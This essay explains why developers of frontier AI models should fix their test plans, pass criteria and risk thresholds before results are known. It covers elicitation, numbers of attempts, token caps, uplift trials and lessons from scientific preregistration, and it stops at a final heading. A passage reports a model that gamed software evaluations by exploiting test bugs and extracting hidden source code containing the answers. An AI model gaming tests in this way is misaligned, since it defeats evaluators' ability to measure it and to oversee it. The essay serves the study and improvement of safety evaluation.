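# Setting evaluation criteria and risk thresholds before frontier AI results are known

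## What it means to fix criteria before testing a frontier model

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. They use the results to decide whether to release the model and with which protections. Fixing criteria means writing down, before anyone has seen a result, how the tests will run, what result will count as dangerous and what the company will do if it gets that result.

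One reason to fix criteria before testing is that the company that wants to sell the model usually also designs the tests, runs them, interprets the results and decides whether the model crossed a line the company itself set. A developer that holds a model back for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to produce. They also found few outside assessments of whether developers follow their own safety policies, and no standardised external audits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that most developers keep the testing team separate from the team that builds the model. This helps, but both teams still work for the same company and towards the same launch date.

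### Basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available when it is built. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether such a model could contribute to severe harm. These tests vary widely in cost and realism. Testers can run an automated quiz on laboratory biology within days. Measuring uplift (how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it) takes far longer because it requires volunteers, some with access to the model and some without.

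Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and repeated attempts that testers use to draw out a model's full ability. A low score can mean that the model cannot do the task or that the testers failed to get it to. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) raises the problem that a model that looks incapable in testing may turn out to be capable once someone prompts it differently, trains it further or gives it more tools. Some developers therefore test a version of the model that refuses fewer requests, since a determined attacker might get past the refusals. If elicitation is weak, a rule-out, the conclusion that a model has not reached a dangerous level, is unreliable.

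Developers set out their rules in a safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are two examples. Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, in which the developer promises that if a model has a given capability, it will have given safeguards in place or delay work until it does. The "if" is normally a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. A risk threshold is a limit on harm itself, such as a maximum yearly chance of a cyberattack that does a billion dollars of damage. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI frameworks typically lack the numerical risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power.

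The developer publishes a system card with the model, a report on its testing and safeguards. Outsiders who want to check a rule-out have to start there, but the card often gives too little detail. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), who propose a standard for such reports in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, complain that developers frequently leave out basic details of their methods.

### How the practice arose

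The practice is recent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and Anthropic wrote the first one that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, according to Anthropic (2026). In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), promising to publish frameworks of their own. Each company was to name the thresholds beyond which it would deem severe risks intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it had chosen them, and set out what it would do if a model reached them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not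 keep its risk below the threshold. The promises are voluntary, and companies may define a threshold by capability, estimated risk or the safeguards around a model, as long as someone can assess whether a model has breached it. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024). METR counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025, and California, New York and the European Union have begun to require them by law.

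### From threat to response

A developer takes several steps to get from a worry about a model to a decision about it, and can settle something in advance at each step. In a hypothetical case, a developer has trained a new model and wants to know whether criminals could use it for cyberattacks.

| Link | What it is | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | An account of who could do harm with the model, and how | A small gang with ordinary IT skills uses the model to take over hospital networks and demand a ransom |
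| Capability threshold | The ability that would make the threat serious | The model can give such a gang significant help in taking over a defended network |
| Test | The task that stands in for the real one | The model attacks 20 simulated networks, with ten attempts at each |
| Pass criterion | The result that counts as below or above the threshold | Below the threshold if the model takes over fewer than four networks |
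| Verdict | The finding on whether the model has reached the threshold | The model takes over five networks, and a committee meets |
| Required response | What the developer must do next | Only vetted security firms get access until monitoring for misuse works and thieves cannot easily copy the model |

The developer can write down its threat model, including the gang's skills, budget and targets, before the test. If it does not, a result of five captured networks will lead it to have second thoughts about the gang, such as whether criminals would pay for ten attempts or whether hospital staff would notice the first nine. These are fair questions, but they were just as fair a month earlier, when the answers could not yet help or hurt anyone.

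The terms "significant" and "defended" in the capability threshold are similarly open to interpretation. A developer that has not defined them before the test can decide afterward that a network without a full-time security team did not count as "defended".

A test plan can name the exact version of the model, its tools, the computing budget and the number of attempts. Elicitation is the part most likely to depart from the plan, because testers can always try another prompt. If they stop when the score looks reassuring and carry on when it looks odd, the score will partly depend on when they chose to stop. The Frontier Model Forum suggests matching the effort to what real adversaries could manage, and leaving some margin, because outsiders often find better ways to use a model in the months after its release.

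A pass criterion written before the test determines which figure counts as the result. If the developer had not written one, and the model took over five of the 20 networks in nine successful attempts out of 200, one analyst could report that it captured 25 percent of the networks and another that it succeeded in 4.5 percent of attempts. A third might discover that two of the five captured networks had a password left in a log file by mistake, remove them, and report three out of 18. All three reports would be accurate, but each would give a reader quite a different view of the model. A careful criterion also covers what to do about faulty networks, and the simplest rule is to inspect all 20 before the test begins.

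The limit of four also reflects a judgment about how cautious to be. Simulated networks are usually easier to attack than real ones, so a few captures do not prove that the gang would succeed. But a developer that waits for proof may have a dangerous model before its safeguards are ready. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to good practice for developers, therefore recommends "buffer" thresholds, set low enough to trigger action before a model reaches the level of real concern.

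Even with a clear score, the committee still has to reach a verdict. It may also have a report from human experts who attacked the same networks with the model's help, and that report may conflict with the score. The developer can fix in advance who decides, which evidence they will weigh and, most importantly, how they will treat doubt. In some fields, doubt is normal. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the studies ended. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway. A developer that commits in writing beforehand to treating doubt as crossing the threshold does not have to decide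 the question again each time a product is waiting for release.

The required response comes last, when pressure is greatest. A developer that promised "monitoring for misuse" might end up only planning to monitor, or monitoring only some customers. To prevent this, the developer can specify the safeguards, the test that will show whether they work, and what happens if they do not. In the Carnegie Endowment piece's example, a developer that cannot meet the conditions should not deploy the model or even store it.

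### Bias without bad faith

The verdict in the invented case can be biased even if nobody lies. In *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people are more likely to reach the conclusions they want, but only as far as they can build seemingly reasonable justifications for them. If that is right, the size of the bias depends on how many plausible arguments are available. There are many in AI evaluation because the science is young, and writing a criterion in advance rules out some of them.

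Trying to be honest does not seem to be enough to prevent bias. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found that affiliation with one side of a dispute biased people's judgments even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgments matched their public ones, which suggests that they believed what they said. Company auditors are a closer parallel to AI developers, since auditors are paid by the companies they audit. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that such professionals are often unaware of how far their conflicts of interest have compromised them. Neither paper studied people who evaluate AI models, so the findings support a general expectation about the field, not an accusation against any company.

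In the invented case, the bias would probably enter through the search of the log files. The stray passwords the analyst found were a real fault, and they made the test worse. But if the model had captured only three networks, people might not have looked for faults at all. Other faults might have lowered the score, such as a simulated network that crashed just as the model was about to take it over. When people search for errors only after an unwelcome result, the corrected score can still be wrong even if each correction is sound.

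A written criterion also constrains a tester who has warned for years about AI-assisted cyberattacks and so has reasons to read an ambiguous result as alarming. It does much less to prevent fraud. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars. A company willing to do that could easily get around a criterion it had written itself, and only outsiders with access to the evidence could detect the fraud.

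### Four things a developer can fix

"Fixed in advance" can refer to the test plan, the pass criterion, the threshold, or the procedure for changing any of these. A developer can fix one and leave the rest open, so readers need to know which one a given promise covers.

Developers usually fix a capability threshold before testing. METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve published frameworks. However, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve developers, judged many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. The UK government had proposed a stricter standard in 2023, asking for observations specific enough that several people with the same information would agree on whether a model had met the threshold.

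Test plans and pass criteria get less attention. The Frontier Model Forum says some developers may at times choose to preregister, the scientific practice of recording methods and analysis before seeing the data. In their reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which results would rule a capability in or out, what evidence would overturn the developers' conclusions, and whether they registered those conditions beforehand. Without such a statement, readers cannot assume that a developer with "predefined thresholds" also set the passing score in advance.

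The Forum points out that testers often discover an evaluation's flaws only while running it, so preregistration may sometimes be undesirable. The UK government has also said that no set of tests can yet reliably detect every risk, and that developers should take account of surprises too. Both objections are right about the state of the science, but they count only against a plan that can never be changed. A developer can meet them by deciding beforehand who may approve a change, for what reasons, and whether they may do so once the results are known.

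That last condition matters most, and developers can easily leave it out. METR found provisions for updating the policy in all twelve frameworks. Signatories of the commitments that the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced in Seoul promised to publish their reasons when their approach changes. That is useful, but it doesn't restrict when they can make the change. The developer in the invented case could raise its limit from four networks to six the day after the test, publish an explanation, and still keep that promise.

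## How analysis choices can change an evaluation's verdict

If a developer raises its limit from four networks to six, others can see the change. But it can also get the verdict it wants without changing the limit, through ordinary choices about how to run the test and what to count. In the early 2010s, psychologists measured how much such choices matter. Their findings also apply to AI evaluations, except that psychologists are tempted to find an effect, while AI developers are tempted to find no dangerous capability.

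### Flexible analysis in psychology

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) reported an experiment in which 20 students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track. According to their analysis, hearing the Beatles song made students nearly a year and a half younger, judging by their dates of birth. The students were real and the statistics were legitimate. The absurd result came from "researcher degrees of freedom", their term for the many defensible choices about which data to collect, which to leave out and how to analyse the rest.

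Psychologists conventionally call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 percent of the time. If they settle the analysis in advance, about 5 percent of studies of a non-existent effect will seem to find it. Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 samples containing no real effect and counted how often a researcher with some freedom in choosing the analysis would get at least one significant result.

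| What the researcher may decide after seeing the data | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| Which of two outcome measures to use, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add ten people per group if the first result is not significant | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to adjust for participants' gender | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three experimental conditions | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

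The choices are hard to police because most of them are reasonable. Simmons and colleagues looked at about 30 published articles and found that researchers used cut-offs from 100 to 300 milliseconds to discard responses as "too fast". None was clearly wrong, so a researcher could justify any of them.

Even an honest researcher who runs only one analysis can have several chances to find an effect if her choice of analysis depends on the data. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, give the example of a researcher who expects Democrats and Republicans to perform differently on a maths problem depending on whether it concerns health care or the military. She can explain a pattern found only among men by saying that men are more ideological, or one found only among women by saying that women are more sensitive to context. She runs one test either way, but she would have run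 a different one on different data. Gelman and Loken write a test fixed in advance as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ is the set of analysis choices. Her test is T(y; φ(y)), because her choices depended on the data.

They add that these choices matter little when differences are large and measurements precise. The same holds for AI. A model that cannot take over a single simulated network under any sensible set-up will pass however evaluators count the results, but the choices can decide the verdict for a model near a threshold.

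### The opposite temptation in safety testing

A psychologist usually needs to find an effect to publish, while a developer that wants to release a model needs to find none. In a review of eight companies' biology tests, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) add that a company may want to avoid the extra safety work that a worrying result brings.

The developer's temptation is also easier to give in to. Small samples and clumsy methods tend to hide real effects, which often leaves a careless psychologist with nothing to publish but gives a careless safety tester the low score the company was hoping for. The tester can get that score by stopping early, without trying several analyses. The 5 percent convention for statistical significance doesn't help, because it limits how often researchers find an effect that isn't there, while the serious mistake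 in a safety test is missing a real one.

### Which model, with which safeguards and tools

Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and testers have to choose which to test. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, report that their employer, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The newer one became the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. Other changes between the two rounds of testing may explain part of the difference, but a plan that named only "Mythos Preview" would have allowed either result.

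Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes two opposite ways of choosing which model snapshot's results to use. In a trial of whether Sonnet 4 could help people plan a biological weapon, Anthropic tested an earlier snapshot that it thought was probably less capable than the final model. For one of its virology tasks, it reported the best performance across several snapshots. The second approach is safer when the goal is to rule out a dangerous capability.

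Turning the safeguards off can change the verdict even more. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, tested four models on chemistry questions related to weapons. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both had accuracy of 70 to 75 percent. But when given 39 openly dangerous requests, o1 complied with only 10 to 15 percent and GPT-4o with about half. A tester who looked only at behaviour with safeguards on would think o1 was much less worrying than GPT-4o, although someone who stole both models and removed their refusals would get about the same help from each. The verdict also depended on the accuracy limit, since both OpenAI models were too capable under a limit of 60 percent but all four models were acceptable under a limit of 80 percent.

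Removing safeguards does not always raise the score. On one virology task in Anthropic's card, the final models with safeguards did better than variants Anthropic had trained not to refuse. A cautious plan would test both versions and count the higher score.

Testers also decide what help the model gets while it works. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The extra submissions raised scores by 25.2 percentage points when the testers told the model whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they did not. The effect of ordinary tools is harder to measure from published results. For example, Anthropic ran LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, without the search and bioinformatics tools it supplied in other tests, and gave no LAB-Bench score with those tools for comparison.

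### How many attempts, and how long

If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 20 percent, this chance is 20 percent for one attempt, 67 percent for five and 89 percent for ten. A developer could truthfully report any of these figures for the same model.

Repeated attempts at a task are not fully independent, since a model may fail for the same reason every time, but scoring the best of many attempts can still give a much higher result than the average. On a set of difficult biology questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.45 on average, but 0.81 when Anthropic took the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic treated the average as the more faithful figure because someone misusing the model could not tell which of the 30 answers was right. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling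 of General LLM Agents* (2026) supports this reasoning with tests of ten leading models, in which parallel attempts brought limited gains because the models struggled to identify their own correct answers.

A ransomware gang, by contrast, knows at once whether it has got into the network, so success in any of ten attempts is the more realistic measure for that threat. The threat model should therefore determine the number of attempts, which a developer can work out before testing. Anthropic's argument for using the average is sound, but the company presented it alongside the scores, so readers cannot tell whether the argument or the scores came first. On its virology tasks, the company counted the best of five attempts instead of the average.

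The token budget can also change a verdict. Testers cap how many tokens (short chunks of text) a model may read and write, and a model that reaches the cap counts as having failed. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports how the cap affects a model's 80 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80 percent of the time. For one recent model on cyber tasks, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the horizon from about 40 minutes to about four hours. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert roughly 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens, so testers using a cap of 10 million would have concluded that none of the models could complete it.

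A larger token budget raises scores much more on some benchmarks than on others. McFadyen and colleagues raised the cap from 1 million to 10 million tokens on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and found average gains of about 12 points. On HealthBench, a medical test, going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points. A tester can check whether a cap is too low by seeing whether scores are still rising when the budget runs out. On AISI's short cyber tasks, scores were still rising for all ten models at 50 million tokens.

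A low cap can be justified. AISI kept its 2.5 million limit because success rates without it were so high that it could no longer calculate time horizons or compare models. But a score that is useful for comparing models is not necessarily suitable for a rule-out, and a developer could easily use it for one anyway.

### What counts as success

An evaluation's verdict can depend on which baseline a score is compared with. When Anthropic ran the difficult biology questions, nobody had measured human performance on them, but researchers at SecureBio, the organisation that wrote them, expected experts to score about 0.10. Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45, more than four times the expected expert score. Anthropic instead compared it with Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model that had scored 0.41, and took the small difference as weak evidence against a large jump in ability. It also warned that comparisons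 with earlier models can hide a gradual rise past an important threshold, and declined to base a strong rule-out on this one.

Analysts have even more choice in how they report partial success. AISI divides the attack in The Last Ones into 32 steps. In an earlier round of tests, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens, and the best single run by any model completed 22. An analyst could report that no model finished the attack, that Opus 4.6 completed 31 percent of the steps on average, or that one model completed 69 percent in its best run. The last figure may be the most relevant when assessing the risk from a gang that can do some of the steps itself.

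The grading rubric can also change between tests. *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, reported the model's uplift on the bioweapons evaluation as about 2.1×. Anthropic's next system card reported it as 1.53× under an updated rubric from Deloitte, the consultancy that graded the answers. If both figures describe the same trial, the new rubric removed about half of the measured improvement over the control group.

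The analyst in the invented case removed two networks with stray passwords. Testers face the same question with contaminated tasks, whose answers the model may have seen in training. A recent case of cheating shows how much exclusions can matter. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model often exploited bugs in the tests or broke the rules, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50 percent time horizon in three ways:

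| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Under METR's standard rule, GPT-5.6 ranked roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Having a standard rule kept METR from picking the most convenient figure, but it did not make the measurement sound, and METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals. Discarding the runs in which the model cheated was not a neutral option, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were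 most informative.

### Running the test again

Even with every choice above settled, a dangerous model can pass by chance. Suppose a developer will treat a model as dangerous if it solves at least half of 20 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 60 percent. The model will solve nine or fewer tasks, and so fall below the threshold, about 13 percent of the time. If the developer runs the test three times and is allowed to report the lowest score, the chance of reporting a score below the threshold rises to 1 − 0.87³, or about 34 percent.

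Few developers would openly choose the lowest of three scores, but rerunning the test after each alarming score, up to three runs in all, and stopping at the first reassuring one gives the same 34 percent chance of clearing the model. The developer may have a real reason for each rerun, such as a crashed server or a badly worded task. This is Gelman and Loken's problem in reverse. The developer reports one run, but would have run the test again if the score had been different. With a larger test of 200 tasks, even the lowest of three scores would clear this model less than 1 percent of the time. Where a large test is too expensive, a developer can say beforehand what would justify a rerun and commit to reporting every run.

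### An uplift estimate near its threshold

Reruns are rarely practical in uplift trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found that only one of seven companies, Anthropic, had reported such a trial, for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, which Anthropic regards as the most easily accessible alternative to its model. The other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed.

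The control group scored 25 percent on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent. Dividing by the control score gives an uplift of 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. Anthropic had judged that uplift of up to 2.8× would keep risk acceptable and that 5× or more would add significant risk. Both models were below 2.8× on the best estimates. If the control group had scored 22 percent instead of 25, Opus 4 would have been above 2.8×.

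Anthropic reported the control and Opus 4 groups' scores as plus or minus 13 points and the Sonnet 4 group's as plus or minus 11, but did not say what these ranges represent. If they are standard deviations among the nine participants in each group, a rough 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4's uplift runs from 1.8× to 3.6×. If they are already 95 percent margins on each average, the interval runs from about 1.4× to 4.4×. Both intervals include 2.8×, so the trial cannot establish whether the true uplift is above or below it. For Sonnet 4, the upper end is about 2.5× on the first reading and 3.0× on the second, so a strict rule might clear it on the first but not the second.

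A developer can handle this uncertainty in several ways:

- It can go by the best estimate, in which case Opus 4 passes.
- It can require the whole interval to lie below the line, in which case Opus 4 does not pass.
- It can act only if the whole interval lies above the line, in which case Opus 4 passes comfortably.

The last rule gives a developer a reason to run a small trial, because a wide interval will almost never lie entirely above the threshold. Requiring the whole interval to lie below the threshold instead gives the developer a reason to recruit more people. A developer that picks its rule after seeing 2.53× is in effect picking the verdict. Anthropic decided that the result was close enough to the threshold that it could not rule out the need for stricter safeguards. That was the cautious reading, but Anthropic had not specified in advance how close a result had to be to lead to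 that conclusion.

Ho and Berg noticed that the upper threshold, five times the control group's score of 25 percent, would be 125 percent. No model could have reached it unless scores could exceed 100 percent. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also unattainable if it means the difference between the groups' scores, since that difference could be at most 0.75. A developer can check beforehand that its threshold is attainable for any plausible control score.

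### From several tests to one verdict

The uplift trial was only one of the tests Anthropic used to decide whether Claude Opus 4 needed the stricter safeguards known as ASL-3. The other tests gave mixed results.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 | Line reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Above 2.8× | 2.53× | No |
| Virology task 1 | Above 80% (below 50% rules out) | 83% | Yes |
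| Virology task 2 | Above 80% (below 50% rules out) | 72% | In between |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above it | Yes |
| Weapons knowledge | At least as good as experts on 27 of 33 questions | 17 of 33 | No |
| Evading DNA-order screening | A viable design that evades several screens | Viable or evasive, never both | No |
| LAB-Bench | Human level on all four parts | Three of four | No |

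Opus 4 would have crossed the threshold if reaching any one line were enough, but not if it had to reach a majority of them. Outside experts also questioned the model over three days and reported substantially increased risk in parts of the process, but Anthropic had set no fixed threshold for their report. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

Sonnet 4 also beat the experts on the virology questions with images, and it landed in the middle zone on both virology tasks, where Anthropic's own rule called for additional evaluation. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold. It discounted the image questions because even Claude Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts on them. That is reasonable for a test that no longer separates models, but it also means that Anthropic stopped counting the expert baseline once models had beaten it. A developer could decide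 in advance which test carries the most weight and what will replace a test that every model passes.

### Different readings of the same results

Psychologists sometimes give the same data to many teams and compare their conclusions. No such study of a dangerous-capability evaluation seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, but outsiders have reinterpreted published results. *How to game the METR plot* questions METR's time horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet because only six tasks took between two and four hours, and most of those came from hacking contests. The model may have failed them because Anthropic had been careful about cyber skills, not because the tasks were long. In the discussion below the piece, a reader pointed out that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from under two hours to more than 20.

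Ho and Berg's reading of Anthropic's biology results is the closest case to a second opinion on a release decision. They did not think companies' existing tests gave strong evidence that AI could help amateurs build biological weapons, partly because the tests left out physical obstacles such as access to a laboratory. But they thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying stricter safeguards to Opus 4, because the tests did not rule out the danger either. An analyst who wanted strong evidence of danger before restricting a model could have accepted everything they wrote about the tests and still recommended releasing Opus 4 without those safeguards.

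## What preregistration has done in science, and how far the analogy goes

Preregistration is scientists' main protection against flexible analysis. Researchers in medicine and psychology have used it long enough to show what it changes and how often they depart from their published plans.

### Three ways to register a study

For an ordinary preregistration, researchers write a plan and deposit it on an independent website, which dates it and prevents later edits. When they publish their results, readers can compare the two. This only works if the plan is fairly detailed. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) checked plans for a research question, the variables and how the researchers would measure them, the sample size, the procedure and the statistical model. A plan that specifies all of these precisely rules out the four kinds of choice that Simmons and colleagues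 simulated. But usually nobody reviews the plan, and researchers who dislike their results can still leave them unpublished.

Clinical trials have public registries, such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which the United States created under a 1997 law. Investigators enter the trial's purpose, design, eligibility criteria, locations, and primary and secondary outcomes. The primary outcome is the measure that decides whether the treatment worked, such as deaths from heart disease within five years. The registry keeps old versions of each entry, so readers can see whether someone changed the outcome partway through the trial. Registration mainly keeps investigators from choosing the outcome after seeing the results. The full analysis plan normally goes in a separate protocol, which investigators might not publish.

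In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect any data. If it accepts the plan, it promises to publish the study whatever the result. This limits the researchers' choices, as ordinary preregistration does, and also stops the journal from rejecting a study because the result was null. *Registered Reports*, an early special issue of the journal *Social Psychology*, demonstrated the format with 15 articles that repeated earlier experiments.

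### Positive results with and without registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large heart trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two (8 percent) did. Investigators registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

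Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the investigators had been free to choose their main measure after seeing the results, the success rate might have stayed close to its old level.

However, other things changed at around the same time, which confounds the comparison. Kaplan and Irvin could reject some explanations, since the share of placebo-controlled trials, for example, was about the same in both periods. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute had taken a direct part in nearly 80 percent of the later trials. Very large trials also often find no benefit. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, only 33 of 120 very large trials significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

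Twelve of the 25 registered trials had received their first funding before 1997, the year the law creating the registry was passed, so some investigators had probably started work well before they registered. They had still named a primary outcome before publication, but that is a weaker safeguard than naming one before the first patient enrolled.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the first hypothesis tested in each of a set of psychology registered reports with the first tested in each of 152 randomly sampled ordinary papers. The results supported 44 percent of these hypotheses in the registered reports and 96 percent in the ordinary papers. Some of this gap probably arises because journals promise to publish registered reports even when the results are null. Researchers also choose whether to use the format, and may prefer it for ideas they doubt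 or for repeating other people's experiments. The comparison cannot separate these effects from the effect of a fixed analysis plan.

Ordinary preregistration, without the promise of publication, seems to do less. A comparison of 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered found almost identical shares of positive results, 69 and 68 percent. The researchers had to count results differently in the two groups, which may have hidden a difference. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 people compared with 116, and more of them included a power analysis, a calculation of how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. Larger samples and power analyses would be valuable in AI testing too.

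### How often researchers depart from their plans

The effect may be modest partly because many researchers don't follow their plans. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues compared all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015 with their protocols or registry entries. They counted a change as correct if the article disclosed it, and found that the articles correctly reported 76 percent of the primary outcomes and 55 percent of the secondary ones. The articles also included 365 new outcomes without disclosing that they were new, an average of more than five per trial.

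Goldacre and colleagues sent five journals correction letters about 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. Some editors objected that a planned outcome can turn out to be a poor one. Pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", according to a response quoted in *COMPare*. That is a fair point about plans, but it does not rebut the letters, because the reporting guidelines that all five journals endorsed let investigators change an outcome as long as they say so. Goldacre and colleagues did this themselves when they added two outcomes at the end of their own study.

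Larger studies have found similar problems. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* reports that a primary outcome changed between registration and publication in 130 of 389 trials. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* reports that the published primary outcome differed from the registered one in 26 percent of 413 trials. In another 13 percent, the registered outcome was too vague to tell whether it had changed.

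Claesen and colleagues found even more deviations in psychology, though they checked more aspects of each study. They examined the first articles to earn a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*, which had not reviewed the plans. They excluded 11 of the 38 plans because they could not tell which document was final or because the plan lacked basic details. Of the 27 remaining studies, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every deviation. The other 24 did not fully disclose at least one deviation. Some deviations were trivial, such as a slightly larger sample than planned, but the most common undisclosed ones involved the statistical analysis and the rules for excluding data, where a researcher has the most room to change the result.

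### A registered test can still be a bad one

A researcher who follows a preregistered plan exactly may still learn little if the test is poor. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model could help someone grow a virus. It registers a multiple-choice quiz and a passing score, runs the quiz as planned and reports the result honestly. If quiz scores are only weakly related to success in a laboratory, the developer still doesn't know whether the model could provide that help.

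In psychology, the deeper problem may be weak theory. A vague theory can lead to predictions that many rival theories would also make, so a correct prediction is poor evidence for it, even if the prediction was registered in advance. Haeffel (2022), in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, notes that published studies support nearly all of their hypotheses, which would be surprising if researchers were making predictions that could easily fail. In AI evaluation, the equivalent of a theory is an account of how a test score relates to real-world harm, and registering a threshold does not supply that account.

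The best reply to this objection is that registration helps readers judge how severe a test was. A severe test of a claim is one that the claim would probably fail if it were false. Readers of a registered plan can see whether the researchers gave themselves one chance to succeed or twenty. They can still see this after a change of plan if the researchers report the change, which is why *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* accepts that deviations may improve a study but insists that researchers report them. For a rule-out, the claim is that the model lacks a dangerous ability, so a severe test would probably reveal the ability if the model had it. The biology quiz would not meet that standard, and a published plan would let outsiders point this out before the developer relied on the result.

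This reply assumes that the registered plan covers the claim the researchers eventually make. *High Replicability of Newly-Discovered Social-Behavioral Findings Is Achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023) reported that new findings held up well when researchers repeated the experiments, and argued that this justified confidence in methods meant to make research more rigorous. Leif Nelson, one of its 17 authors, had co-written *False-Positive Psychology*.

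The journal *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the article in September 2024. According to the retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), the authors stated that they had preregistered their work, but they had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind the claim in the article's title. They had also chosen outcome measures and analyses "with knowledge of the data". The retraction followed an investigation that began with a critique by two outside researchers, Bak-Coleman and Devezer, and lasted more than seven months, according to the blog post *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024). The case shows that even experts can describe a study as preregistered when its main claim was not, though it does not show that preregistration fails when researchers use it properly.

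### A preregistered uplift trial

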